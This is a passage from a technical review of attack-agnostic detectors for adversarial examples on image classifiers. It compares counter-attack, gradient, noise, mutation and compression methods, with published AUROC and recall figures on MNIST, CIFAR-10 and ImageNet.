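z = (n − μ) / σ

where n is the number of iterations for the received input, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine inputs. (If those counts don't follow a normal distribution, a transformation brings them closer to one.) The detector flags the input if z is below −1.28, which should happen for 10% of genuine inputs. If genuine inputs take 60 iterations on average with a standard deviation of 20, an input that takes 14 has a score of −2.3.

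The combined detector uses all four counter-attacks and flags an input only if at least three of them flag it. This would cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.4% if their false alarms were independent, but would leave it at 10% if they always occurred on the same inputs. A genuine image close to a boundary is probably easy for all four attacks, so the true rate should be well above 0.4%.

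AUROC for the L-infinity version of BIM was as follows:

| First attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.988 | 0.899 | 0.976 |
| JSMA | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| DeepFool | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.987 | 0.918 | 0.973 |

The weaker CIFAR-10 network, the source of the CLEVER scores, gave 0.998 for Carlini-Wagner but 0.864 for BIM. Strangely, Carlini-Wagner inputs were harder to detect on the better network, but DeepFool inputs weren't. Zhao and colleagues took networks and attacks from different earlier projects, so the Carlini-Wagner settings may have differed between the two networks.

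The nearest-neighbour detector with all four counter-attacks averaged 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, using the L2 version of BIM as the only counter-attack did slightly better, at 95.1%. The standard-score detectors did about as well as the nearest-neighbour ones without being trained on any attacks. All these figures are for oblivious attackers.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, reran the standard-score version with the L-infinity BIM counter-attack. On ImageNet, the method detected at least 97.5% of the inputs from each of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, it detected over 99% of BIM and Carlini-Wagner inputs but only 81% of FGSM ones. It also flagged 12% to 14% of genuine images, depending on the dataset, which is above the intended 10%.

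### What detection by counting costs

Zhao and colleagues measured the cost in queries to the classifier:

| Data | Counter-attack | Queries, adversarial | Queries, genuine | Recall | Genuine inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM | 16 | 148 | 99.8% | at least 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 14 | 65 | 93.0% | at least 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 6 | 33 | 92.6% | at least 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Decision-based | 252 | 744 | 87.7% | at least 74.0% |
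| ImageNet | BIM | 1 | 4 | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet | JSMA | 6 | 67 | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | Decision-based | 143 | 451 | 93.9% | 88.0% |

BIM and JSMA require little enough computation for many uses, unlike CLEVER. The decision-based attack needs many times more queries, but it lets an outside party run the detector without access to the network's gradients.

Genuine inputs take more queries to test than adversarial ones, and they make up most of the traffic. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping the second attack once its query count reaches the detector's threshold. This doesn't change which inputs the detector flags, because any input that reaches the threshold has already passed. For BIM on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 35 queries, so a genuine image would need at most 35 instead of an average of 65.

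On CIFAR-10, the detector is allowed to flag up to 26% of genuine images. Zhao and colleagues chose this limit to match the false positive rate of an earlier detector, but it is far too high for practical use. On ImageNet, the averages are one and four queries, so an operator has only a few thresholds to choose from and can't set a false positive rate of, say, 1%. Smaller steps would give finer counts but take more queries.

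AttackDist, another counter-attack detector, uses the Lp norm of the second perturbation rather than the number of steps. According to Morimoto and colleagues, it assumes that attack algorithms find perturbations close to the smallest possible, and that the smallest possible perturbation ends close to the boundary. Both assumptions are needed, because an attack that finds a poor solution can end far from the boundary even when the best solution would end close to it.

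The norm of the counter-attack's perturbation can distinguish inputs that take the same number of steps. If each step moves every pixel by 0.001, every input between 0.001 and 0.002 from the boundary in L-infinity may take two steps. The norm separates these inputs only if the counter-attack also refines its last step, for instance by repeated halving. Otherwise, their perturbations all have a norm of 0.002. Another advantage of the norm is that it hardly changes when the step size is halved, whereas the step count roughly doubles.

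### Recovering the original label

Rejecting an adversarial input isn't enough for some uses. Morimoto and colleagues give the example of an altered stop sign. If a car discards the image, it won't stop, but braking at every suspicious sign is dangerous too. The car has to identify what the sign was before the attack.

The method takes inputs that a separate detector has flagged and assumes they are all adversarial. It attacks each one until its predicted class changes, then outputs the new class. Because it doesn't have to distinguish genuine inputs from adversarial ones, it needs no threshold or training.

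For this step, Morimoto and colleagues tried BIM, DeepFool and a version of FGSM that computes the gradient once and then keeps moving in that direction until the class changes.

They first tested untargeted attacks, with 1,000 images for each combination of seven attacks and three datasets. The network had classified every image correctly before the attack. The method recovered over 90% of the original labels in every combination, and the choice of second attack made little difference to the result. On CIFAR-10 it recovered at least 99.1% of the labels for every attack except one. A 2022 method by Kao and colleagues, which alters the image regions that the classifier relied on, recovered 58% of the labels for FGSM on CIFAR-10, though on different images.

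BIM inputs returned at least 99.7% of the time here but almost never in Worzyk and Kramer's CIFAR-10 experiment, probably because the attack's settings differed. The BIM perturbations here had a mean L2 length of 0.27, while a single standard step of 0.05 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image would have a length of about 2.8. The software must have searched for much smaller steps that still worked. This made BIM close to a minimum-norm attack, which it probably wasn't in the earlier experiment.

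Morimoto and colleagues expected trouble with black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients. The method recovered at least 99% of the labels after one of these attacks, HopSkipJump, which ends with a search along the boundary. LocalSearch was harder because it changes a few pixels at a time and has no mechanism for settling at the boundary. The recovery rate for LocalSearch on CIFAR-10 was 91.1%, the lowest in the experiment.

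Even this rate is surprisingly high, given that LocalSearch perturbations on CIFAR-10 had a mean L2 length of 5.76, about 37 times that of Carlini-Wagner. But the second perturbation averaged at most 0.035, because LocalSearch stops when the class first changes and so leaves the image close to a boundary.

The second perturbation doesn't have to reverse the first. Morimoto and colleagues measured the cosine between the second perturbation and the reverse of the first, which is 1 for an exact reversal and 0 for a right angle. On CIFAR-10, with DeepFool as the second attack, the cosine was 0.98 for inputs first attacked with Carlini-Wagner and 0.008 for those first attacked with LocalSearch. The second perturbation only has to move the input back into the original class's region, which can happen far from the original image.

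Labels are harder to recover after targeted attacks. Morimoto and colleagues ranked the classes by the network's confidence in the genuine image and aimed attacks at those ranked second to fifth. The second attack remained untargeted because the defender doesn't know the right class. The table shows the share of labels recovered with DeepFool as the second attack.

| Data | First attack | 2nd class | 3rd class | 4th class | 5th class |
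|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 96.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 99.7% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 99.5% | 89.1% | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 99.2% | 92.0% | 88.2% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 91.5% | 38.5% | 24.1% | 14.4% |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 98.7% | 89.2% | 83.1% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | JSMA | 99.3% | 89.8% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
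| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 68.7% | 63.5% | 56.7% |

When FGSM targets the fifth class on CIFAR-10, the method does little better than guessing at random among the nine other classes, which would be right 11% of the time. FGSM moves in a straight line until it reaches the target, and its mean perturbation grew from 1.06 for the second class to 9.18 for the fifth. HopSkipJump's perturbations on ImageNet were also very large, with mean lengths of 40 to 53.

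Morimoto and colleagues describe two ways recovery can fail. A third class's region may lie between those of the wrong class and the original class, so the second attack reaches it first. Or the wrong and original regions may touch, but the gradient points towards another class. They show an example of each in a two-dimensional map of the network's features. Such maps distort distances, so they illustrate these explanations but don't show how often each applies.

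The result also depends on the detector. When Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with the BIM version of *Attack as Defense* on ImageNet, they recovered the correct labels of 98.2% of adversarial images. But the method always changes the class, so it mislabeled every genuine image that the detector had flagged, which was 12.4% of the genuine images. The combination therefore makes fewer errors than the classifier alone only if more than about one image in nine is adversarial.

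## Can noise or local sensitivity reveal the same thing more cheaply?

A single gradient of the loss separates minimum-norm adversarial inputs from genuine ones about as well as a counter-attack does, and takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Fixed-budget attacks are harder to detect. The noise test with the best published results on them needs hundreds of forward passes and doesn't measure closeness to the boundary. Some other detectors respond mainly to how far an input is from the training data, and these tend to improve as perturbations grow, while detectors that rely on smallness get worse.

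### The length of one gradient

The loss gradient is much longer near a decision boundary, as the linear example showed. Li and colleagues call its length input sensitivity:

S(x) = ‖∂L(x, ŷ)/∂x‖₂

Here ŷ is the class the network predicts, so the defender doesn't need the true label. A defender could set a threshold on S using genuine inputs alone. Li and colleagues instead feed the whole gradient, with one entry per pixel value, into a neural network. Their detector isn't attack-agnostic, because they train this network on both genuine and adversarial inputs.

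They also trained a detector on the pixels themselves. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 against attackers who ignored the detectors. DDN is another minimum-norm L2 attack.

| Attack | Detector using the gradient | Detector using the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DDN, untargeted | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| FGSM | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.86 | 1.00 |
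| PGD, targeted | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The pixel detector can't distinguish minimum-norm inputs from genuine ones at all, but it detects every fixed-budget attack. The gradient detector does best on minimum-norm inputs. Results on 20 ImageNet classes were almost the same.

The gradient detector scored 0.95 on FGSM, which is surprising because gradient length didn't clearly separate L-infinity inputs from genuine ones. The network probably also uses the gradient's pattern across the image, which has no obvious connection to distance from the boundary.

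Li and colleagues combine the two detectors by using the more confident output, which is the one with lower entropy. If the pixel detector gives a 99% probability of an attack (entropy 0.08) and the gradient detector gives 30% (entropy 0.88), the combination uses the pixel detector's output. The combination scored at least 0.98 on every attack and dataset.

### Curvature, and directions in which images barely vary

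*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) also uses second derivatives of the loss. Its detector, HEAD, combines a curvature feature with a feature computed without the classifier.

The curvature feature is computed from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. HEAD sums the entries' absolute values. It does the same for the outputs of 12 intermediate layers, which gives 13 numbers per image.

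To save time, Cheng and colleagues approximate the Hessian by the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix

G = Jᵀ H J

where J contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input, and H the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Computing J takes roughly one backward pass per class, which is ten on CIFAR-10 but 1,000 on ImageNet. The approximation leaves out the curvature of the scores themselves. In a network of ReLU units, this makes little difference because the scores are linear within each polytope.

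The rest is largely another measure of closeness to the boundary. In the linear example, G = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is the probability of the predicted class. With w = (3, 4), the absolute values of the entries of wwᵀ sum to 49, so the feature is about 0.0000001 for the genuine point and 12 for the attacked one, even though the scores have no curvature. The whole difference comes from the softmax, as it did for the gradient. An attack that goes far past the boundary makes p(1 − p) tiny again.

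HEAD's other part is the least-significant-component feature. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in the space of images and ranks them by how much genuine images vary along each. People normally keep the directions with the most variation. Cheng and colleagues keep the 32 with the least, because even a small perturbation can stand out there. If genuine images have variance λ along a direction, a perturbation r that is independent of the image can multiply this variance by at most

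1 + ‖r‖²/λ

so a smaller λ leaves more room for a visible effect.

Suppose genuine images have a standard deviation of 0.01 along each of the 32 directions. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. If it spreads evenly over all 3,072 directions, its component along each is about 0.031, or three standard deviations. A perturbation of length 0.15, the median for DeepFool in an earlier experiment, would have components of 0.0027 if spread the same way, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The feature would easily reveal the large perturbation but miss the small one. Real attacks are somewhat easier to spot than evenly spread perturbations, because FGSM perturbations had larger components along the least significant direction than random noise did.

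Cheng and colleagues fit a model of normal behaviour to the 45 numbers from genuine images and flag inputs that don't fit. Fitting the model requires no attack examples, but they chose its settings by a grid search and report the best results, so the detector isn't fully attack-agnostic. The settings mattered for both models they tried. A one-class support vector machine did much better with one kernel (the function that measures how similar two inputs are) than with any other. A kernel density estimator did about equally well with every kernel, but only if the amount of smoothing suited the kernel.

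On CIFAR-10, HEAD's AUROC was at least 0.999 for PGD, FGSM and BIM with a budget of 8/255, 0.94 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.85 for DeepFool. A detector that relied on closeness to the boundary should detect DeepFool easily, so much of HEAD's performance probably comes from the least significant components. Leaving out the curvature feature lowered the average AUROC over eight attacks from 0.949 to 0.885, and leaving out the least-significant-component feature lowered it to 0.860.

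### The log-odds test

Roth and colleagues add random noise to the input and record how the class scores respond. Let y be the predicted class and z any other class. The log-odds between them are the difference in their scores, f_z(x) − f_y(x), which is negative as long as y leads. For noise η, the shift in log-odds is

g(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

A positive shift means that z has gained on y.

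Some shifts are normal. For example, noise might make most cats look slightly more like dogs to the network, but not more like trucks. Roth and colleagues therefore compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the shift for every pair of classes, using genuine training images. They standardise each new shift as (g − μ)/σ and average it over many noise samples. The test flags the input if this average exceeds the threshold for any class z.

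Suppose the network labels an image "cat", and adding noise raises the score for "dog" by 3.5 points relative to "cat". If the average gain for genuine cat images is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, the standardised shift is 3. A test with a threshold of 2 therefore flags the image. "Dog" is also the best guess for the image's original class, unless another class exceeds its own threshold by more.

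Roth and colleagues used attacks to tune the test's thresholds, although they call the test completely attack-agnostic. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest recall with a false positive rate below 1% on held-out genuine and adversarial images. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, each with its own threshold, so the test has much more room for tuning than EagleEye, which had a single threshold.

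The full test uses uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian noise at several strengths, with 256 samples for each combination, and takes a majority vote. Four strengths of each type would require 3,072 forward passes per image. A BIM counter-attack needed an average of only 65 queries for a genuine CIFAR-10 image, but the noise test needs no gradients and can process the noisy copies in parallel. Using only the best combination and fewer samples made the test about ten times faster without a large loss in performance.

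The table shows the results for PGD with L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Data | Network | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

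These false positive rates are far below those of EagleEye and most counter-attack detectors. To correct labels, Roth and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the standardised shifts of PGD inputs. It raised the wide ResNet's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy on genuine images only from 96.2% to 96.0%.

### Why the test works on inputs that aren't close to the boundary

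The PGD inputs in this experiment were slightly farther from the boundary than genuine images, so closeness can't explain the results. The log-odds test would fail in the linear example because noise changes a linear score by w·η, which averages to zero wherever the input is. Genuine and attacked points would therefore give the same result.

The averaged shift depends on the shape of the region around the input. For weak Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, it is approximately

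(s²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of the log-odds along all coordinates)

Averaging over the noise cancels the uphill and downhill slopes, leaving only curvature. In a ReLU network, this curvature comes from the borders between polytopes, so the noise must be strong enough to cross them.

A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a genuine image is 0.27 from a flat boundary and its class leads by 0.27 points. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 changes the lead by about 0.01 either way, and by nothing on average. Now suppose an adversarial image is 0.37 from the boundary, but its lead is

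t − ‖s‖²

where t is the position along the adversarial direction, here 0.37, and s is the displacement in the other 3,071 directions. The nearest boundary point is still 0.37 away. The same noise now lowers the lead by 3,071 × 0.01² = 0.31 on average, to about 0.06. The adversarial image is farther from the boundary but much more sensitive to noise, because thousands of slight curves add up.

Roth and colleagues call this shape an adversarial cone. They averaged the network's predictions over planes containing the adversarial perturbation and a random perpendicular direction. Moving from the adversarial image along the random direction shifted the average prediction back towards the original class. The attack had found a direction that changes the features far more than random noise of the same length, and adding noise partly undoes this change.

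Noise alone usually doesn't restore the original label. As the noise grew stronger, the original class gained probability faster than any other candidate, but on average it never became the most likely class. The test therefore measures shifts in score rather than changes of class.

Other results suggest that the test doesn't rely on perturbations being minimal. Recall was nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 iterations of PGD. It rose with the perturbation budget, although part of this rise may come from weak perturbations that failed to change the class. On Carlini-Wagner inputs, recall was 91.6% at a false positive rate of 4.8%, both worse than for PGD on the same network. A detector that relied on closeness to the boundary should do better on Carlini-Wagner than on PGD.

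### Stable under noise, but few steps from another class

Yu and colleagues combine a noise criterion with a search for the boundary. The noise criterion measures how much Gaussian noise changes the vector of class probabilities h(x):

Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁

If noise changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), Δ is 0.6. The detector rejects an input if Δ is too large, or if an attack needs too many steps to move it into a randomly chosen class or into any other class. The noise level is 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, low enough to leave predictions on genuine images almost unchanged.

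Only the noise criterion is fast. It took 0.07 seconds for a genuine ImageNet image, while the two searches, which can run for up to 200 and 1,000 steps, took almost five seconds together.

Genuine ImageNet images can meet both criteria because random noise rarely points towards the nearby boundaries. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 has a length of about 39 in a 224 × 224 image. The search for a random class changes each value by at most 0.03, so its perturbation is at most 11.6 long, yet the search still succeeds for most genuine images.

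An ordinary attack stops where noise easily changes the result, so the noise criterion catches it. An attacker who wants stability under noise has to push the image deeper into the new region, but then other classes are farther away and the search takes longer. In the earlier experiment with 400 iterations, Δ began to overlap for adversarial and genuine images after about 100 iterations, and the step counts began to separate at almost the same point.

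Attackers who tried to meet both criteria faced the same conflict. Yu and colleagues ran PGD against the full detector at different learning rates, with each criterion set to a 20% false positive rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the noise criterion detected 58.5% of the adversarial ImageNet images and the search for a random class detected 20.5%. At 0.1, the noise criterion detected 6.6% and the search detected 72.4%.

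Yu and colleagues call the criteria mutually exclusive, but this doesn't follow from distance alone. Suppose an image is at an L2 distance of 1 from a flat boundary. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 almost never changes its class, because the boundary is ten standard deviations away. But if the boundary's weights are roughly normally distributed, changing every pixel value by 0.005 in the best direction moves the image about 1.5 toward the boundary, enough to cross it. The image therefore meets both criteria whether or not somebody has attacked it. The conflict must come from how real networks arrange their regions, or from the difficulty of optimising for both criteria at once. A better attack might overcome that difficulty.

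The detector caught 97.6% of PGD inputs and 98.1% of inputs from an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, at a 5% false positive rate on ImageNet, when attackers ignored the detector. Both attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.03. With a budget of 0.1, it caught 89.6% and 57.0%, respectively. Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector on data like CIFAR-10, where networks tolerate much less noise and genuine images are comparatively far from the boundary.

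Other groups got worse results. Li and colleagues reran the whole detector on their ImageNet classes and measured an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.91 for minimum-norm attacks, but only 0.54 to 0.60 for FGSM and PGD. In *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020) tested the noise criterion alone with a single noisy copy, and measured an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.69 for five attacks on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Their own detector uses much weaker noise, which could explain much of the gap if they also used it in this test.

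### Changing the network instead of the input

Moving the boundary slightly has much the same effect as moving the input. In 2019, Wang, Dong and colleagues introduced model mutation testing, which makes many altered copies of the network, for instance by adding Gaussian noise to its weights, and keeps those that are still accurate. It then measures the share of these copies that classify the input differently from the original network. Wang and colleagues found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that this share was much higher for adversarial inputs than for genuine ones.

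In the linear example, adding noise with standard deviation 1 to each weight changes the score at x by an amount with standard deviation ‖x‖. The genuine point (3, 4) has a score of 20 and a length of 5, so a mutant reclassifies it with probability Φ(−4), about 0.00003. The attacked point has a score of −0.4 and a length of 0.92, which gives a probability of about 0.33.

An attack barely changes an image's length, so the comparison depends mostly on how far the top class leads in score. An attacker who requires a large confidence margin should therefore be able to avoid detection even if the input stays within a small pixel distance of the boundary.

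Wang and colleagues vary the number of mutants per input by using a sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose 2% of mutants reclassify a typical genuine input and 10% reclassify a typical adversarial one. Each change of class then multiplies the odds of an attack by 5, and each unchanged result multiplies them by 0.92. With error rates of 5% in both directions, the test stops when the product of these factors reaches 19 or 1/19. It flags an input if the first two mutants reclassify it and passes it if none of the first 35 do. Each mutant takes one forward pass, but the defender has to build and store the mutants in advance.

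The defender sets the threshold from the rate at which mutants reclassify genuine inputs, which doesn't require attacks. The defender also chooses the type and strength of mutation, and could tune those on attacks.

### Closeness to the boundary or distance from the data?

Wu and colleagues divide detectors into those that use an input's sensitivity to perturbations and those that use its distance from genuine data. The second group doesn't depend on the attacker keeping perturbations small. Two common detectors in this group use the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input is from the average of its predicted class, relative to the spread of that class. Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how quickly the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance from the input.

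Wu and colleagues' own detector uses both signals. It takes one FGSM step from the received input, from a noisy copy, and from the nearest genuine image with the same predicted class, then compares the directions in which the three steps change the network's features. For genuine inputs, the directions should be similar. The detector repeats the three steps towards each of the four most likely classes, which requires 12 gradients plus the search for a neighbour. A random forest trained on attacks then classifies the input as genuine or adversarial. AUROC averaged 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet over five attacks.

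Detectors based on distance from the data can need a lot of genuine data. In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020) gave two common methods, the Mahalanobis detector and local intrinsic dimensionality, about 400 genuine CIFAR-10 images and no adversarial examples. Their AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.60. With ten times as much data, the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.83 to 0.90, but local intrinsic dimensionality remained near chance for most attacks.

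Drenkow and colleagues propose a method that projects the input's features and the average features of each class into eight random 16-dimensional spaces, then finds the nearest class average in each. It flags the input if the eight results differ too much. This takes one forward pass, and AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.92 to 0.97 with the same 400 images.

Although this method uses distances to genuine data, it may be measuring how close an input is to a boundary between classes. If an input's features are equally far from two class averages, all eight projections agree only about 0.8% of the time. If each projection picks the same class with 95% probability, they all agree 66% of the time. An input that is clearly nearest to one class average would pass even if it were far from all the training data.

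| Detector | Work per input | Use of attack examples | Likely signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity (Li and colleagues) | One forward and one backward pass | Training | Closeness to the boundary |
| Curvature (Cheng and colleagues) | About one backward pass per class | Choice of settings | Mostly closeness to the boundary |
| Least significant components (Cheng and colleagues) | No run of the classifier | Choice of settings | Distance from the data |
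| Log-odds (Roth and colleagues) | 256 forward passes per type and strength of noise | Thresholds | Shape of the surrounding region |
| Two criteria (Yu and colleagues) | Noisy copy, plus up to 1,200 attack steps | Not needed for the noise level | Closeness, or too much distance |
| Model mutation (Wang and colleagues) | One forward pass per mutant | Not needed for the threshold | Small lead in score |
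| Gradient directions (Wu and colleagues) | 12 gradients and a neighbour search | Training | Both |
| Random projections (Drenkow and colleagues) | One forward pass | None needed | Probably closeness in feature space |

One could test which signal a detector uses by moving an image along the line x + tr, where r is a minimal perturbation, and recording the detector's score at each point. A score based on closeness to the boundary should peak where the line crosses it and fall on the far side. In the linear example, the loss gradient has length 1.9 at 0.1 before the boundary, where the input is still classified correctly, and the same length at 0.1 past it. A score based on distance from the data should keep rising with t. Changing the attack's budget is a rougher version of the same test, and by that measure Yu and colleagues' detector relies on closeness to the boundary, while Li and colleagues'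 pixel detector doesn't.

Cheng and colleagues added harmless Gaussian noise to the genuine images. HEAD's AUROC for telling them from adversarial images fell from 0.949 to 0.867 when the noise had a standard deviation of 8/255, and to 0.784 at 32/255. HEAD therefore responds partly to any perturbation, although strong noise can also bring an image closer to a boundary.

Subtracting the adversarial perturbation r from the genuine image x, instead of adding it, would be a cleaner control. The image x − r differs from x by as much as x + r does, and its components along the least significant directions have changed by the same amounts. But in the linear example, x − r is about twice as far from the boundary as x. If a detector flags x − r as often as x + r, it isn't using closeness to the boundary, and moving further past the boundary won't help an attacker evade it.

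## Do these detectors work on attacks and data they were not designed for?

Detectors that test for closeness to the decision boundary work well on new attacks that stop soon after the class changes, even if the attack and detector use different norms, but they work poorly on attacks that continue well into the new class. Most of the newest image detectors use other signals and have higher published scores, though some of the tests behind those scores are weak. New data cause a separate problem, because a threshold that suits one collection of genuine images can flag far too many genuine images from another.

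### What the geometry predicts for each kind of attack

Minimum-norm attacks should leave a clear signal, and so should decision-based attacks, which find the boundary by trial and error. Fixed-budget attacks leave a signal only if they stop early or the budget happens to be just large enough to succeed. The signal from high-confidence attacks weakens as their margin grows.

A visible patch is a sticker or block of pixels, in any colours that work, that an attacker places in the scene. The attacker doesn't try to hide the patch and wants it to work from many angles and distances, which favours pushing the input far past the decision boundary. Detectors that look for inputs close to the boundary should therefore be of little use against patches.

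*A Few Large Shifts* reports a separate AUROC for each attack on Yu and colleagues' detector, which combines a noise test with a search for the boundary. AutoAttack runs several strong attacks within one budget. Square Attack changes random squares of the image within a budget, using the network's output scores but not its gradients.

| Kind of attack | Should it end near a boundary? | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
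|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm (Carlini-Wagner) | Yes | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Fixed-budget, one step (FGSM) | Only by chance | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Fixed-budget, many steps (PGD) | Only if it stops early | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Fixed-budget, several attacks (AutoAttack) | Only if it stops early | 0.54 | Not tested |
| Black-box with scores (Square Attack) | Usually | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Decision-based (HopSkipJump) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
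| High-confidence | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Visible patch | No | Not tested | Not tested |

The CIFAR-10 results mostly fit the geometry. PGD and AutoAttack keep raising the loss after the class changes, and the detector does little better than chance on both. Square Attack normally stops at its first success, which probably explains the detector's high score on it.

Results on ImageNet are inconsistent. PGD was the easiest attack for Yu and colleagues' detector to catch, perhaps because the detector also rejects inputs that are too hard to move into another class. But when Li and colleagues reran it on ImageNet classes, it did little better than chance on FGSM and PGD, so the network and the budget must matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues' counter-attack detector gave more consistent results on ImageNet and detected even FGSM inputs well.

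For decision-based attacks, the best evidence is indirect. A second attack easily returned untargeted HopSkipJump inputs to their original class, which suggests that those inputs were close to the decision boundary.

Detectors that learn from attacks can lose much more performance when the attack changes. One such detector compares an input with a graph of its nearest neighbours among stored images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for PGD was 0.91 when PGD was among its training attacks and 0.63 when it wasn't. For PGD on ImageNet, the same change lowered the AUROC of a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality from 0.98 to 0.53. The loss varies by attack, though. On CIFAR-10, the graph detector's AUROC for FGSM was at least 0.98 whether or not it had trained on FGSM.

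### Layer inconsistency

RLT, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, is based on the observation that an adversarial perturbation often grows sharply at one or two layers of a network. *A Few Large Shifts* compared genuine images with altered versions across 12 combinations of data and network. The growth exceeded its normal range at some layer in 87.5% of cases for attacks and 3.6% for harmless changes, such as cropping.

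A detector never has the original image for this comparison, so RLT uses two substitutes.

The first, recovery testing, uses small networks fitted on genuine images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. It multiplies the logarithm of the average reconstruction error by a measure of how concentrated the errors are in particular layers. With four layers, this measure is 0 if all the errors are equal and 1.39 if all the error is in one layer.

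The second is logit-layer testing, which applies up to six learned image transformations. Training on genuine images favours transformations that change the network's internal features but barely affect its output. The score is high if the output changes a lot relative to the features. The score also includes the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which gives more weight to inputs near the decision boundary. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 for a tie and 0.056 for a 99% prediction, so the tie gets about 12 times the weight.

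RLT uses genuine images to convert both scores to a standard normal scale, then squares them and adds them up. Because it squares the scores, it also flags inputs with unusually low ones. An input with standardised scores of −3 and 0 gets the same total, 9, as one with 3 and 0.

The table gives AUROC for each part. Fitting them required no attacks, so all these attacks are new to the detector.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, recovery | CIFAR-10, logit-layer | ImageNet, recovery | ImageNet, logit-layer |
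|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| PGD | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.9999 | 0.979 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.9999 | 0.971 | 0.922 | 0.941 |
| AutoAttack | 0.9999 | 0.996 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Square Attack | 0.854 | 0.975 | Not tested | Not tested |

Neither part does consistently better on minimum-norm attacks, so the entropy weight is probably not the main source of these results. On ImageNet, both parts do worst on Carlini-Wagner, and the combined detector scores only 0.912 on it. A detector that relied on closeness to the boundary should do best on this attack.

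RLT also did well against SimBA, a black-box attack that used 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10. SimBA fooled the classifier on 94.5% of the images. With RLT set to a 5% false positive rate, SimBA both fooled the classifier and evaded detection on only 2.4% of the images, so RLT caught about 97.5% of the successful attacks.

### Compression

*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) detects attacks by comparing two nearly identical networks. The second is trained further on compressed images and receives a JPEG2000-compressed copy of the image. Compression removes part of the perturbation, so the two networks should disagree more about attacked images than about genuine ones.

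The comparison has three steps:

1. Before deployment, the detector stores a reference distribution of features for every class in each network.
2. For a received image, it makes many noisy copies and measures how far their features are from each class's reference. This gives one list of distances per network.
3. It computes the L2 distance between the two lists and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold, which is 5 on CIFAR-10.

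Recall on CIFAR-10 ranged from 97.8% for Carlini-Wagner to 100% for FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. The results labelled ImageNet ranged from 97.0% to 100%, but they come from 50 classes of TinyImageNet. Its images are only 64 × 64 pixels, so these results are weak evidence of performance on full-sized photographs.

The false positive rate was zero because Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the threshold so that every genuine test image passed, while checking that recall on the attacks remained good. They also used test images to build the reference distributions. A fair estimate of the false positive rate would need genuine images not used in either step.

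This detector apparently responds to the perturbation whether or not the predicted class has changed, and it doesn't seem to use closeness to the boundary. The FGSM attack had a budget of only 0.02, so the network still classified 62.7% of the attacked images correctly. If the detection test used the same images, the detector flagged all of them.

### Image statistics

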